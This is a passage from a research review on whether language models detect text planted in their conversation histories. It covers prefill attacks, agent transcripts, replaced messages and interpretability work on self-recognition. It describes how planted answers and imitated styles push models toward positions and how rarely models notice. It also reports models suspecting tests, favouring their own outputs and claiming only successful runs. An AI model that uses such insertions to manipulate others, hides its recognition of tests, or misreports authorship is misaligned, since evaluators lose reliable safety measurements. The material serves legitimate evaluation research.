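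A further test gave a similar result. The researchers brought back questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent and planted opposing text again. The model resisted more on questions it had answered more consistently, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

### How much the question matters

All these detection rates depend on how the researchers asked. Their standard question named the prefill attack and explained that someone might have inserted text. A plainer version asked only whether the model had written every word of its previous turns. Opus 4.5 did worse with the plainer version on all three kinds of insertion and in both directions.

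Other versions gave the model more help. One used the standard wording but let the model reason before answering. Another still asked for an immediate answer but explained how prefilling works and listed signs to look for, such as an unfamiliar voice or a conclusion the model would not reach. For opposing planted reasoning, balanced accuracy in this comparison was 72% with the standard question, 86% with the list of signs and 96% with reasoning. For opposing planted earlier answers, either form of help raised balanced accuracy from near chance to 69–72%.

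The researchers call the standard rates lower bounds on what Opus 4.5 can detect. That seems right as a statement about ability, but the list of signs changes the task. A model told that an unexpected conclusion may be a sign of tampering can compare the planted opinion with its own, without any particular sense of what it wrote. A high rate after so much prompting also doesn't show that the model would notice tampering during a normal test, where nobody asks about it.

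The result can depend on which of two reasonable questions a model is asked. Nguyen and colleagues asked some models whether they had intended an answer and whether anyone had tampered with it. Several said they had not intended a planted answer but denied that anyone had tampered with it. An earlier post, *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, four people who also co-wrote the planted-answer study, had described the ability to detect planted answers as inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rarely spontaneous.

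Warnings given in advance can change a model's answer as well as its later verdict. Wang and colleagues used a system message to warn models that some assistant text might be planted, and that attackers do this to commit a model to positions it would not endorse. They also told the models to carry on as normal if the text sounded like their own. With this warning, Opus 4.5's detection rate for opposing text rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance rate by 17 to 45 points.

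The warning also made Opus 4.5 more likely to resist answers that were its own. In untampered trials with an earlier answer, the share that counted as resistance rose from 1% to 12%. Developers who warn their agents about inserted text for security reasons might therefore change the results of safety tests that use synthetic histories.

### When the stakes are higher

Harmless questions make the measurement cleaner, but safety tests are about harmful conduct, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with 331 items on more serious subjects. Some asked whether the model would endorse a statement about gaining power, preserving itself or deceiving people. Others asked for everyday moral judgements. As before, the researchers kept only items that the model answered the same way seven times.

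With planted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rate rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 30.1% to 66.3%. Over the same comparison, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy in detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. If the model made no false accusations, it detected only about 5% of the planted reasoning.

Opus 4.5 also pushed back more abruptly. When it resisted planted reasoning, a third of its replies contained a hard break such as "wait" or "hold on", compared with 7.7% on the harmless questions. Yet across the 493 replies in which it resisted, it essentially never suggested that someone else had written the earlier text. In one trial, the planted answer was that waking a niece for school was wrong because it disrupted her sleep. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict and added, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

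In other replies, the model was suspicious of the question. It said one item appeared to be "a test statement about power-seeking" but did not notice the planted text. An evaluator who looked only for claims of tampering would have missed that suspicion.

These results make it harder to predict how detection works in tests of serious misconduct. Detection fell as the planted position became more objectionable, whereas the results on harmless questions might suggest it would rise. This may be because a loaded question gives the model a ready explanation for a strange answer, but the experiment did not test that. It also used short exchanges rather than long records of an agent's actions.

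### The thinking tag and the headline figure

The planted reasoning opened with a visible thinking tag. If only the planted trials had this tag, Opus 4.5 could have done well just by noticing it.

On harmless questions, the untampered answers that Wang and colleagues print beside planted reasoning also open with the tag, while those beside the other kinds of insertion do not. This pattern would make sense if the researchers had also opened the tag in the matching controls. But in the high-stakes variant, an untampered answer printed beside planted reasoning has no tag, so the examples don't show whether they did.

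The tag is unlikely to explain the 34% detection rate, because Opus 4.5 rarely detected planted reasoning that imitated its own answers. Detection was also close to chance in the high-stakes variant, where the planted reasoning had the tag. Opus 4.5 detected 35% of planted openings even though they had no tag.

The 96% balanced accuracy with reasoning is less reliable. The explanations that cited unusual structure in 97% of planted-reasoning cases seem to come from this version of the question, because they cover 1,246 of about 1,300 trials, far more than the standard question would produce. If the controls also had the tag, Opus 4.5 must have used something else to tell them from the planted cases, since 96% balanced accuracy allows a false-positive rate of at most 8%. If the controls lacked the tag, the 96% could mostly reflect how well the model spots a tag.

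The untagged insertions give a safer estimate. By the same counts, Opus 4.5 with room to reason detected about 52% of planted openings and 31% of planted earlier answers, with both directions combined.

### An earlier result on edited reasoning

A 2025 experiment that Wang and colleagues cite had found much less detection. Its researchers told two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, that their reasoning would be edited in half of the trials, then edited it partway through mathematics problems. Even when the researchers removed or inserted a large amount of text, the models reported tampering less than half the time. When the researchers paraphrased a single sentence, both models found it about as often as random guessing would. When they replaced a sentence with "I'm a pirate!", DeepSeek R1 reported tampering in 42.2% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 1.4%.

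Detection was more common when an edit opposed what the model was trying to do. The same researchers instructed DeepSeek R1 to play a harmful medical assistant and to call out any foreign thoughts, then inserted a reminder to give accurate and ethical advice. DeepSeek R1 correctly called the reminder tampering in 38% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 2%, but its stated reason was often that ethical advice contradicted its evil role. This resembles Gemini 3 Flash's sensitivity to direction more than the Claude models' sensitivity to style.

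The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Open-weight models did poorly in both when the planted text was ordinary, and the high detection rates in the later experiment came mainly from Claude models. Many of the 2025 edits also left the argument intact, so a model could ignore them and still solve the problem. There are no published results for the same model in both experiments, so we can't tell from them how much detection improved between 2025 and 2026.

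The studies also differ in what they counted as reasoning. The 2025 researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a visible scratchpad in place of its hidden reasoning, but left out the results because the scratchpad text looked notably different from real reasoning. The reasoning that Wang and colleagues planted for the Claude models has the same weakness, so Opus 4.5's 34% is weak evidence about whether the model would notice a change to its hidden reasoning.

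## Detection in agent transcripts and long conversations

A full agent run gives a model much more to judge than a few sentences of prose do, because it can contain dozens of commands and their output, along with mistakes and corrections. It also gives the model more ways to guess the author correctly without recognising the writing. Wang and colleagues ran two experiments on longer records. In one, they showed models complete runs and asked who had written them. In the other, they replaced one assistant message in an existing conversation and asked whether the new message came from the same source as the rest.

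### Asking who wrote a whole run

The researchers first ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three sets of harmless tasks: 50 software repairs from SWE-bench, 100 simulated agent tasks, and 100 ordinary chats, such as a hobbyist asking for gardening advice. For the simulated tasks and the chats, they used Petri, a tool in which a second model, called the auditor, plays the user.

The researchers then reloaded the saved runs and added a question at the end about who had generated the assistant's messages. Each model judged its own runs and other models' runs, so the researchers could measure how often it said it hadn't generated messages that were its own. They again scored the answers by balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance.

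A model that receives a reloaded transcript has no memory of writing it, so *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cognitive abilities, treats self-recognition as noticing regularities in text rather than remembering. In that benchmark, a model has to tell its own continuation of a short passage from the human original. Telling one model's run from another's is presumably harder, since models tend to write more like each other than like people.

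Wang and colleagues put the question in four ways, the last three of which they also used in the planted-answer experiment:

- **Standard:** Did the model generate the earlier messages, or did someone insert them? The model answered first and explained afterwards.
- **No mention:** The plainer question, which did not bring up insertion.
- **Reasoning:** A question that named the prefill attack and let the model reason first.
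- **Detailed:** The version with a list of signs to look for.

The table gives balanced accuracy, rounded to the nearest percent, for four of the six models. The other two, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored fairly close to 50% in nearly every condition.

| Transcripts | Model | Standard | No mention | Reasoning | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 | 54 | 52 | 77 |
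| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 53 | 78 | 86 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 77 | 81 | 67 |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.2 | 41 | 42 | 55 | 58 |
| Simulated agent tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 | 50 | 64 | 73 |
| Simulated agent tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 46 | 75 | 63 |
| Simulated agent tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67 | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| Simulated agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | 64 | 78 |
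| Chats | Claude Opus 4.5 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 52 |
| Chats | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Chats | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 50 | 42 | 55 |
| Chats | GPT-5.2 | 74 | 54 | 66 | 73 |

Small differences in these scores mean little. If each model did every task once, it had only 50 of its own SWE-bench runs to judge, and guessing alone could put its score up to eight points above or below 50%. For the other two sets, the margin is about six points.

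### Different strengths on different transcripts

With the standard wording, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on SWE-bench, about chance on chats, and at chance on simulated agent tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 41% on SWE-bench, 74% on chats, and 73% on simulated agent tasks. The results on simulated agent tasks don't fit the explanation that Opus 4.5 recognises agent work and GPT-5.2 recognises conversation.

GPT-5.2 did well on both sets of Petri transcripts and badly only on SWE-bench. Petri's auditor adapts to the assistant, so different assistants receive different messages from the simulated user. A model could recognize its own transcripts by those differences as well as by the assistant's writing. GPT-5.2's poor score on SWE-bench may partly reflect success bias, its tendency to claim successful runs as its own and disown failed ones. If the other models' runs succeeded more often than its own, this bias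 would push its score below 50%.

The Claude models also had an easier task than GPT-5.2, because the researchers didn't test them against runs by other Claude models. Opus 4.5 had to distinguish its own runs from those of GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not from Sonnet 4.5's. Its 80% result therefore doesn't show whether it would notice a replayed run from an older Claude model, which is a common way to build a test.

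### How the wording changes the ranking

On SWE-bench, Opus 4.5 appears far better than Opus 4.6 at recognising its own work when the question uses the standard wording (80% against 54%), but the order reverses with the reasoning version (52% against 78%). A researcher who had tried only one of these questions could not have seen that the ranking depends on which one is used.

Opus 4.6 probably detected some difference between the runs, despite its low score with the standard wording. It labelled nearly every run as not its own, which by itself pulls a score towards 50%. The detailed wording raised its score to 86%, the highest in the experiment, perhaps because the list of signs gave it a standard for deciding when to answer "not me".

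The wording that did not mention insertion had the most consistent effect. With it, 15 of the 18 scores across six models and three sets of transcripts fell within six points of chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the clearest exception, scoring 77% on SWE-bench, higher than with the standard wording. Most of the models could tell the text from their own only when someone suggested it might not be theirs.

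Wording can have just as large an effect in other experiments. When Nguyen and colleagues asked about intention, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B claimed planted answers 74 percentage points less often than ordinary ones. When they asked about tampering, the difference disappeared because the model nearly always said no. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the model even more help in their prefill-detection experiments by telling it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer.

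### Replacing a single message

Whole runs are realistic, but they make it hard to compare models. One model may solve a software problem in ten steps while another fails after forty, so each model has a different set of its own and other models' runs to tell apart. A high score may come from differences in the length, format or success of those runs as much as from any skill at recognizing its own.

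The second experiment removed these differences by showing every model the same conversations. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public datasets, OASST1 and HH-RLHF, on coding, research, data analysis, and professional and creative writing. They made 14 versions of each, for a total of 2,772 items. Two versions were unaltered controls. In the other twelve, a different text replaced one assistant message:

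- six used replies by six different models;
- one used a reply by GPT-4o-mini with a different persona;
- one used a paraphrased reply by GPT-4o-mini;
- three used replies in which one model imitated another's style;
- one used a passage from an unrelated dataset.

They then tested 14 models. The design made the results more comparable, but none of the models had written the original conversations. The experiment therefore measured whether a model notices that one message doesn't match those around it, not whether it recognises its own writing.

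If an evaluator takes a real run of the disk-space agent and rewrites only the message in which the agent deletes the backup, the history contains the kind of mismatch that the experiment measured. If another model wrote the whole history, the assistant messages may all match each other, so the tested model has to compare them with its own way of writing to detect the scripting. The first experiment is closer to this second case.

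### AUROC

For each item, the researchers pointed to one assistant message and asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited it. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each cut-off from 100 to 0, this curve plots the share of replaced messages rated above the cut-off against the share of original messages rated above it.

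The area under it has a simple meaning. Take one replaced message and one original message at random:

AUROC = P(replaced message gets the higher rating) + ½ × P(the ratings are equal)

A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The score depends only on the order of the ratings, so a model that is suspicious of every message is not penalized as long as it rates the replaced messages as more suspicious than the others.

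The results below leave out the passages from an unrelated dataset, which were too easy. The last column shows how well the models located the inserted sentences.

| Model | AUROC | Locating inserted sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.66 | 0.54 |
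| Mistral Small 24B | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Opus 4.6's score of 0.80 means it gave the replaced message the higher rating in about four out of five such pairs, which is well above chance but far from reliable. If the ratings for each kind of message follow bell curves of equal width, 0.80 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 72% at the best cut-off. The researchers also told the model which message to examine, which nobody would do in an ordinary test.

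### Scores below one half

GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, worse than guessing, because it usually rated the original messages as more suspicious than the replacements. Its ratings still distinguished the two, and reversing them would give a score of 0.66, level with GPT-5.2.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why this happened. These models may have treated polished text as genuine, which would lead them to prefer the replacements. The original conversations include short, casual replies, like those in the exchange about crime in Richmond, while the replacements came from newer models that write in full, orderly paragraphs.

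Familiarity with a particular model's style explains less. Each tested model found replacements about equally hard to detect, whichever of the six models had written them. Imitation and paraphrasing did not help hide the replacements, and several models found those versions slightly more suspicious than the rest. In the planted-answer experiment, by contrast, Opus 4.5 missed nearly all insertions by a writer who had seen samples of Opus 4.5's answers. Telling a writer to imitate a style may be much less effective than providing real examples of it.

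The models also had to choose the most likely source of a replaced message from five options. Opus 4.6 was right 86.6% of the time. Random choice would score 20%, but answering "other model" every time would score around 80%, because 11 of every 13 scored items contained a replacement, nearly always by another model. This result therefore adds little to the AUROC.

### Finding the inserted sentences

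Models that were good at detecting a replaced message were often bad at marking inserted sentences. Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC for detection but an F1 score of only 0.12 for marking sentences. GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 score, 0.55, but rated replaced messages as less suspicious than originals.

F1 combines precision, the share of marked sentences that really were inserted, with recall, the share of inserted sentences that the model marked. The researchers had replaced whole messages, so the correct answer was always to mark every sentence. In the Richmond conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 marked one of 13 sentences, because that sentence's friendly tone and exclamation mark stood out. Its precision was 1 and its recall was 1/13, so its F1 was about 0.14.

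The researchers conclude that detection and localisation are separate abilities. Detection relies on comparing a message with the rest of the conversation, whereas localisation requires comparing sentences within one message. That may be right, but the wording of the question could also have caused much of the gap. It asked which sentences, if any, a different source had inserted or modified, and a careful reader could take this to mean only some were foreign. A model that marked every sentence would have scored a perfect 1, because the score excluded unaltered messages, where marking everything would have been wrong. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the Claude models don't know which text is foreign.

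### What models do when nobody asks

In a final task, the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversation. A system message told them to do so naturally, and the user asked for more help. Each model produced 2,772 continuations, of which 2,376 followed a replaced message. Three of the 14 tested models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also served as judges. They recorded whether each reply carried on as normal, asked for clarification, corrected something or refused, and whether it mentioned tampering.

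Each model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of the altered conversations, or fewer than 24. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 spontaneously disavowed earlier text. In one such case, Opus 4.5 objected that it would never boast of identity theft.

Claude Sonnet 4 did not comment on even obvious insertions when it continued the conversations. After the stray LangChain passage, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the software. In the Richmond conversation, it kept the formal, structured style of the planted message, which it had called suspicious when asked.

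The instructions may have lowered these rates. A model that stopped to question its own earlier words would arguably not be continuing naturally.

### Dormant, or used in silence

These results could mean that models compare styles only when someone asks them to, or that during ordinary work they notice text they didn't write and act on it without saying so. In the first case, the ability would do little to distort a safety test, but in the second it could change the results without any sign of this in the transcript.

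The Richmond example supports the dormant reading, since a model that had silently rejected the planted message would have had little reason to copy its style. The near-chance scores when the question didn't mention insertion also support it. If the models had already noticed foreign text, they should have said so when asked directly whether they had written every word.

Some of the evidence could fit a model silently using its recognition of foreign text. Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the LangChain passage, as a model would if it had recognised the passage as foreign, but any sensible reply would have ignored it too. Opus 4.6 carried on as normal 13 percentage points more often after replaced messages than after original ones, because it asked for clarification slightly more often in the unaltered conversations. Suspicion of the replaced text would more likely have had the opposite effect. The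 replacements may have been clearer, leaving less to ask about. Averaged over all 14 models, the difference was under three points.

For ordinary conversations, then, the dormant reading fits better, but the case for extending it to agent tests is weaker. The judges sorted replies into four broad categories, so they could have missed a small change such as a more cautious choice of command. They also saw only the final reply, so they would have missed any doubt that appeared only in a model's hidden reasoning. And the conversations mostly gave suspicious models no reason to act differently, whereas an agent deciding whether to delete a second backup does have a reason.

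In March 2026, Africa and colleagues had also found that spontaneous remarks were rare, but they worked on the later experiments too, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Newer models

The newest models in these two experiments were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on their successors. The closest recent work is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026), which reports on tests of a wide range of models. In these tests, researchers inject a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. Shiller found that other factors could account for much of what had looked like self-knowledge. This is a reason to be cautious about high detection scores too, although Shiller did not test whether models recognise inserted text.

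Newer Claude models mostly did better in the message-replacement experiment, with AUROC rising from 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.80 for Opus 4.6. If that trend has continued, the published figures understate what current models can do. Evaluators could check this by rerunning both experiments on current models, since the experiments only require supplying whole past turns, which the interfaces of the newest Claude and Gemini models still accept.

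## How a model recognises its own text

A model can judge who wrote a transcript from features of the text, its own reaction to the text, or both. The answer "not me" looks the same in each case, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by recording and changing models' internal activity, mostly in open-weight models.

Researchers have found signs of at least two processes by which a model recognises its own text. A model trained as an assistant is more certain about the next word when it reads its own writing, even if nobody asks who wrote it. When someone does ask, the answer seems to come from a different process, which compares the text with information the model stored before the text began.

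### Recognising and favouring

Developers often use language models to grade model-written text, and a model that recognises its own work might give it better marks. To test this, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

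All three models did worse when they saw only one summary. GPT-4 was very reluctant to claim any summary, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 claimed too many. Most of the ten models tested in *Know Thyself?* (2025) shared GPT-4's reluctance, and most scored below the 90% they would have reached by always saying "no". These tendencies make yes-or-no answers a poor guide to what a model can distinguish, which is one reason to look for signs of recognition inside the model.

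### A direction that controls claims of authorship

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) studied one small chat model from Meta. It seemed very good at picking out its own writing, but much of its success came from length, because its texts were usually longer than the others. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model mostly lost the ability to tell its own texts from those of other chat models. It could still tell its own texts from human writing, which the base model (the same model before its training as an assistant) could not do.

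The researchers then looked for the source of these verdicts. As a model processes each token, its layers pass along a list of numbers called activations. The average difference between activations in two situations is called a direction, and adding it back in later to see its effect is called steering. For their comparison, Ackerman and Panickssery used 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, where the model had judged both correctly.

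Adding the resulting direction around the middle of the model made it claim authorship in essentially every case, whoever had written the text. Subtracting it made the model deny authorship just as reliably. Adding it did not change the model's answers to an unrelated yes-or-no question, so the direction was not just making the model more likely to say yes. Applying the direction only while the model read a text, and not while it answered, also changed its answer about who wrote the text.

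A model's claim to have written something therefore depends on an internal state that can be switched on for any text. The experiment shows less about what switches it on in normal use. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the model's verdicts were only weakly and inconsistently related to how predictable the text was, with correlations of 0.16 at most, even though a model should find its own writing easy to predict.

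### Entropy and surprise

Asvin G. and Lindsey studied predictability in more detail, and measured how a model reacts to text when nobody asks about authorship. Their experiments rely on two quantities. Before each token, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The surprise of the token w that actually comes next is:

S = −ln p(w)

The entropy is the average surprise the model should expect if it draws the next token from its own probabilities:

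H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every possible token v. Both quantities are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Suppose a model reads "The disk is almost" and gives "full" a probability of 0.9 and "empty" 0.1. The surprise is 0.11 nats if "full" comes next and 2.30 nats if "empty" does. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33 nats. If the two words were equally likely, the entropy would be 0.69 nats. Low entropy means the model is confident about the next word, and high surprise means a word with low probability came next.

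### More certainty on its own text

For Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger chat model from Meta, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. The gap is large, but web pages differ from chat answers in many ways besides who wrote them.

A fairer comparison used five chat models from different developers, which all answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Asvin G. and Lindsey then had each model read all the answers and measured its entropy as it read. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. Because this was true of all five, it can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text than the rest. It also held when the researchers told all five models to talk like pirates, so the effect doesn't depend on a model's default voice.

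Entropy also fell further when the answers were in the assistant's turn than when they were in the user's turn or had no chat markers. A synthetic history puts text the model didn't write in the turn where its predictions are otherwise most certain.

The effect grows with model size. The researchers compared two or three models in each of four size classes. Models with about 2 billion parameters were no more certain on their own text than on other models' text, while those with about 70 billion had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own. Because the smallest models showed no gap, the claim in the paper's abstract that on-policy entropy is three to four times lower across size classes can't apply to this comparison between models' answers.

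The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no difference between the five sets of answers. This alone is weak evidence, because the chat version had written the answers that counted as its own. A second experiment fixes the problem with OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. Each copy read its own text:

| Stage of training | What the model learns from | Lower entropy on its own text? |
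|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predicting large amounts of text | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example answers | Only in the assistant's turn |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse answers | In all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a program can check | In all three formats, by a wider margin |

The second and third stages used text the model had not written during training. A model therefore doesn't need training on its own output to react to it differently from other text. This surprised the researchers. They suggest that training makes the model more confident during the assistant's turn, so it meets fewer surprising words there, which further increases its confidence.

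The researchers also tested something close to a synthetic history. They took conversations with the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B and replaced its turns with ones written by a small Qwen model. The internal patterns that track entropy and surprise then pointed in almost entirely different directions. The chat model and the format were unchanged, so the difference must come from the text. It might reflect the lower quality of a much smaller model's writing as well as its authorship.

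### How surprise feeds into uncertainty

To see how one unexpected word affects what follows, Asvin G. and Lindsey stopped a model at a fixed point, added one token, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the model's first choice to unlikely ones. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the added token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise. The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, or how much more surprising the token was than the model should have expected. The coefficient a measures how strongly the model reacts to excess surprise, and β is the relative change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

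The reaction a was similar in all three conditions: the chat model at the start of an answer, the chat model on web text, and the base model on web text. β was close to zero for both models on web text and strongly negative for the chat model at the start of an answer. The table illustrates this for a model that starts at 0.5 nats, using invented values of a = 0.2 and, for chat, β = −0.3.

| Surprise of the added token | Relative excess surprise | New entropy on web text (β = 0) | New entropy in chat (β = −0.3) |
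|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | −0.8 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 nats | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2.0 nats | 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

In chat, the model becomes more certain even after a token that was about as surprising as expected. When it writes its own answer, surprise matches entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) on average, so it grows more certain as the answer goes on. Text by someone else tends to contain more tokens to which the model gave low probability, and each of these raises its entropy again.

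However, the chat measurements all come from the first token of an answer, which often determines its topic. Entropy might fall less steeply in the middle of a long message.

Higher surprise seems to cause higher entropy. Llama's entropy rose when the researchers steered it towards its internal pattern for high surprise, and fell when they steered it towards low surprise. The model also has an internal pattern that tracks entropy itself, but steering along it changed almost nothing.

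### A plan before the first word

A chat model often appears to settle on a topic before it begins to answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food, and collected 50 answers to each. The chat version named far fewer different topics than the base version for every request.

The researchers then tested what happens when planted words go against such a plan. They took the first few words of the model's own answer to a specific request, such as "Haggis is" from a request to describe haggis. They placed these words after either the specific request or the open one and let the model continue. In the chat version, entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after the open request in all eight cases. (One sentence in the paper says the reverse, but the paper's figure and discussion both support this result.) The base version showed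 the opposite pattern, perhaps because the choice of food was wide open until the planted words named one.

The model had written all the planted words itself, so style can't easily explain the result. How certain the model was after the same two words depended on the request they followed. So even a history written in the tested model's own style could make it less certain, if the agent in the history does something the model would not have done at that point. Whether this extra uncertainty changes what an agent does is a separate question.

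### Swapping the stored plan

Asvin G. and Lindsey edited a model's key-value cache to test whether the model uses its plan when asked whether it wrote a text. When a model reads a token, each layer stores two sets of numbers for it, called keys and values. The model uses these numbers to process later tokens without processing the earlier text again. The numbers stored for the user's words can therefore hold more than the words themselves, including early signs of the answer.

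The experiment ran as follows:

1. The user made one of the open requests, here the one about food. The researchers either let the model choose a food or began the answer for it with "Haggis is".
2. The model completed its answer. A system message had told it to check its answer afterwards for signs of prefilling and give a verdict.
3. The researchers replaced the keys and values stored at the user's words with those from the specific request to describe haggis. They left everything stored for the answer as it was.
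4. The model gave its verdict.

As described earlier, this swap made the model stop reporting planted openings that it had otherwise caught. It also made the model report a planted opening when the model had freely chosen another food. In each of the eight topics, at least one choice of when to begin the swap produced this false alarm. The swap can therefore change the verdict in either direction, making text look genuine if the stored data match it and planted if they don't.

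The researchers conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. However, the keys and values at the user's words also encode the request. After the swap, the model in effect attends to a request to describe haggis, and "Haggis is" is a normal way to begin the reply. The model may instead have checked whether the answer fitted the question, as any reader could.

The trials without a swap are some evidence for the stored plan, because the model called haggis planted even though it is a good answer to a request for any food. But "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to open that answer, and the system message had told the model to look for openings it would not naturally choose.

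### Two routes to recognition

Two results from the cache experiment count against the simplest explanation, which is that a model notices its own rising uncertainty and reports it when asked.

One is that the swap still changed the verdict when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. By then the model had processed the whole answer, along with any surprise and uncertainty it caused. If the verdict had relied on a record of that uncertainty, changing the data stored at the user's words should have made little difference, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it is needed.

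In the other, more direct test, the researchers split the effect of the swap into two parts, one along the internal patterns that track entropy and surprise, and one containing everything else. The first part alone did not change the verdict, and the second alone reproduced the full change. This rules out only the patterns they had identified, and the model might also represent surprise in other ways.

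*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), a companion paper, provides more evidence from the same Llama model. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence summaries. For famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, the probability was near zero, although the model had almost memorised them and its entropy on them was very low. So being easy to predict isn't enough for a model to identify a text as its own. The model also gave a similar probability for summaries written by its base version, which suggests it was judging whether it could have written a text.

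Another result in the same paper seems to suggest the opposite, but it doesn't show that authorship claims depend on entropy. Asvin G. had the model write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, then asked the ordinary assistant whether it had written them. The more the assistant's entropy on a text exceeded the character's own, the less likely it was to claim the text, with a correlation of −0.81. But a pirate's voice would raise the assistant's entropy and also differ from the assistant's own writing by any other measure, so the assistant could have rejected the text for another reason.

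If there are two routes, a model may react to a synthetic history without being able to report anything about it. This fits the earlier finding that models almost never mention planted text unprompted. The uncertainty arises automatically as the model reads, but the model may not make the comparison needed for an explicit report until someone asks.

### Planting the intention as well as the word

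*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) describes a test that avoids the main problem with the cache swap by changing what the model seems to have had in mind without substituting another request. Lindsey, working mainly with Claude Opus 4.1, gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced it to reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually called it an accident.

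In other trials, Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. Lindsey found this pattern by recording the model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracting the average for 100 other words. The model was then much more likely to accept "bread" as its own choice, and it made up a reason the word had occurred to it.

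Two controls make the result more convincing. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, so the disturbance alone was not enough. Adding the "bread" pattern after the forced reply, during the question about it, didn't have the effect either. The pattern had to be there before the word appeared, as a real intention would be. The model seems to check what it had been about to say, rather than only working out afterwards what it would probably have said.

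The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, and weaker in many of the others. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable and points out that injected patterns never occur in normal use. The planted reply was also a single unrelated word, which is about the easiest kind of planted text for a model to disown.

A model could make this kind of check without remembering an earlier run, because it predicts what comes next at every point in a transcript, including just before each assistant message. In the disk-space history, it would have some prediction of the agent's next step at the end of the folder listing, and it could compare that prediction with the deletion that follows.

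### Sensing that something is wrong

A model might also notice that something is odd without being able to say what. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected patterns for 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told each model that a researcher might be injecting a thought and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

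At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in any trial without an injection. But they named the right concept less than 14% of the time at every layer. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while right ones took as many as 43. The models seem to have detected a disturbance first and then guessed at its content.

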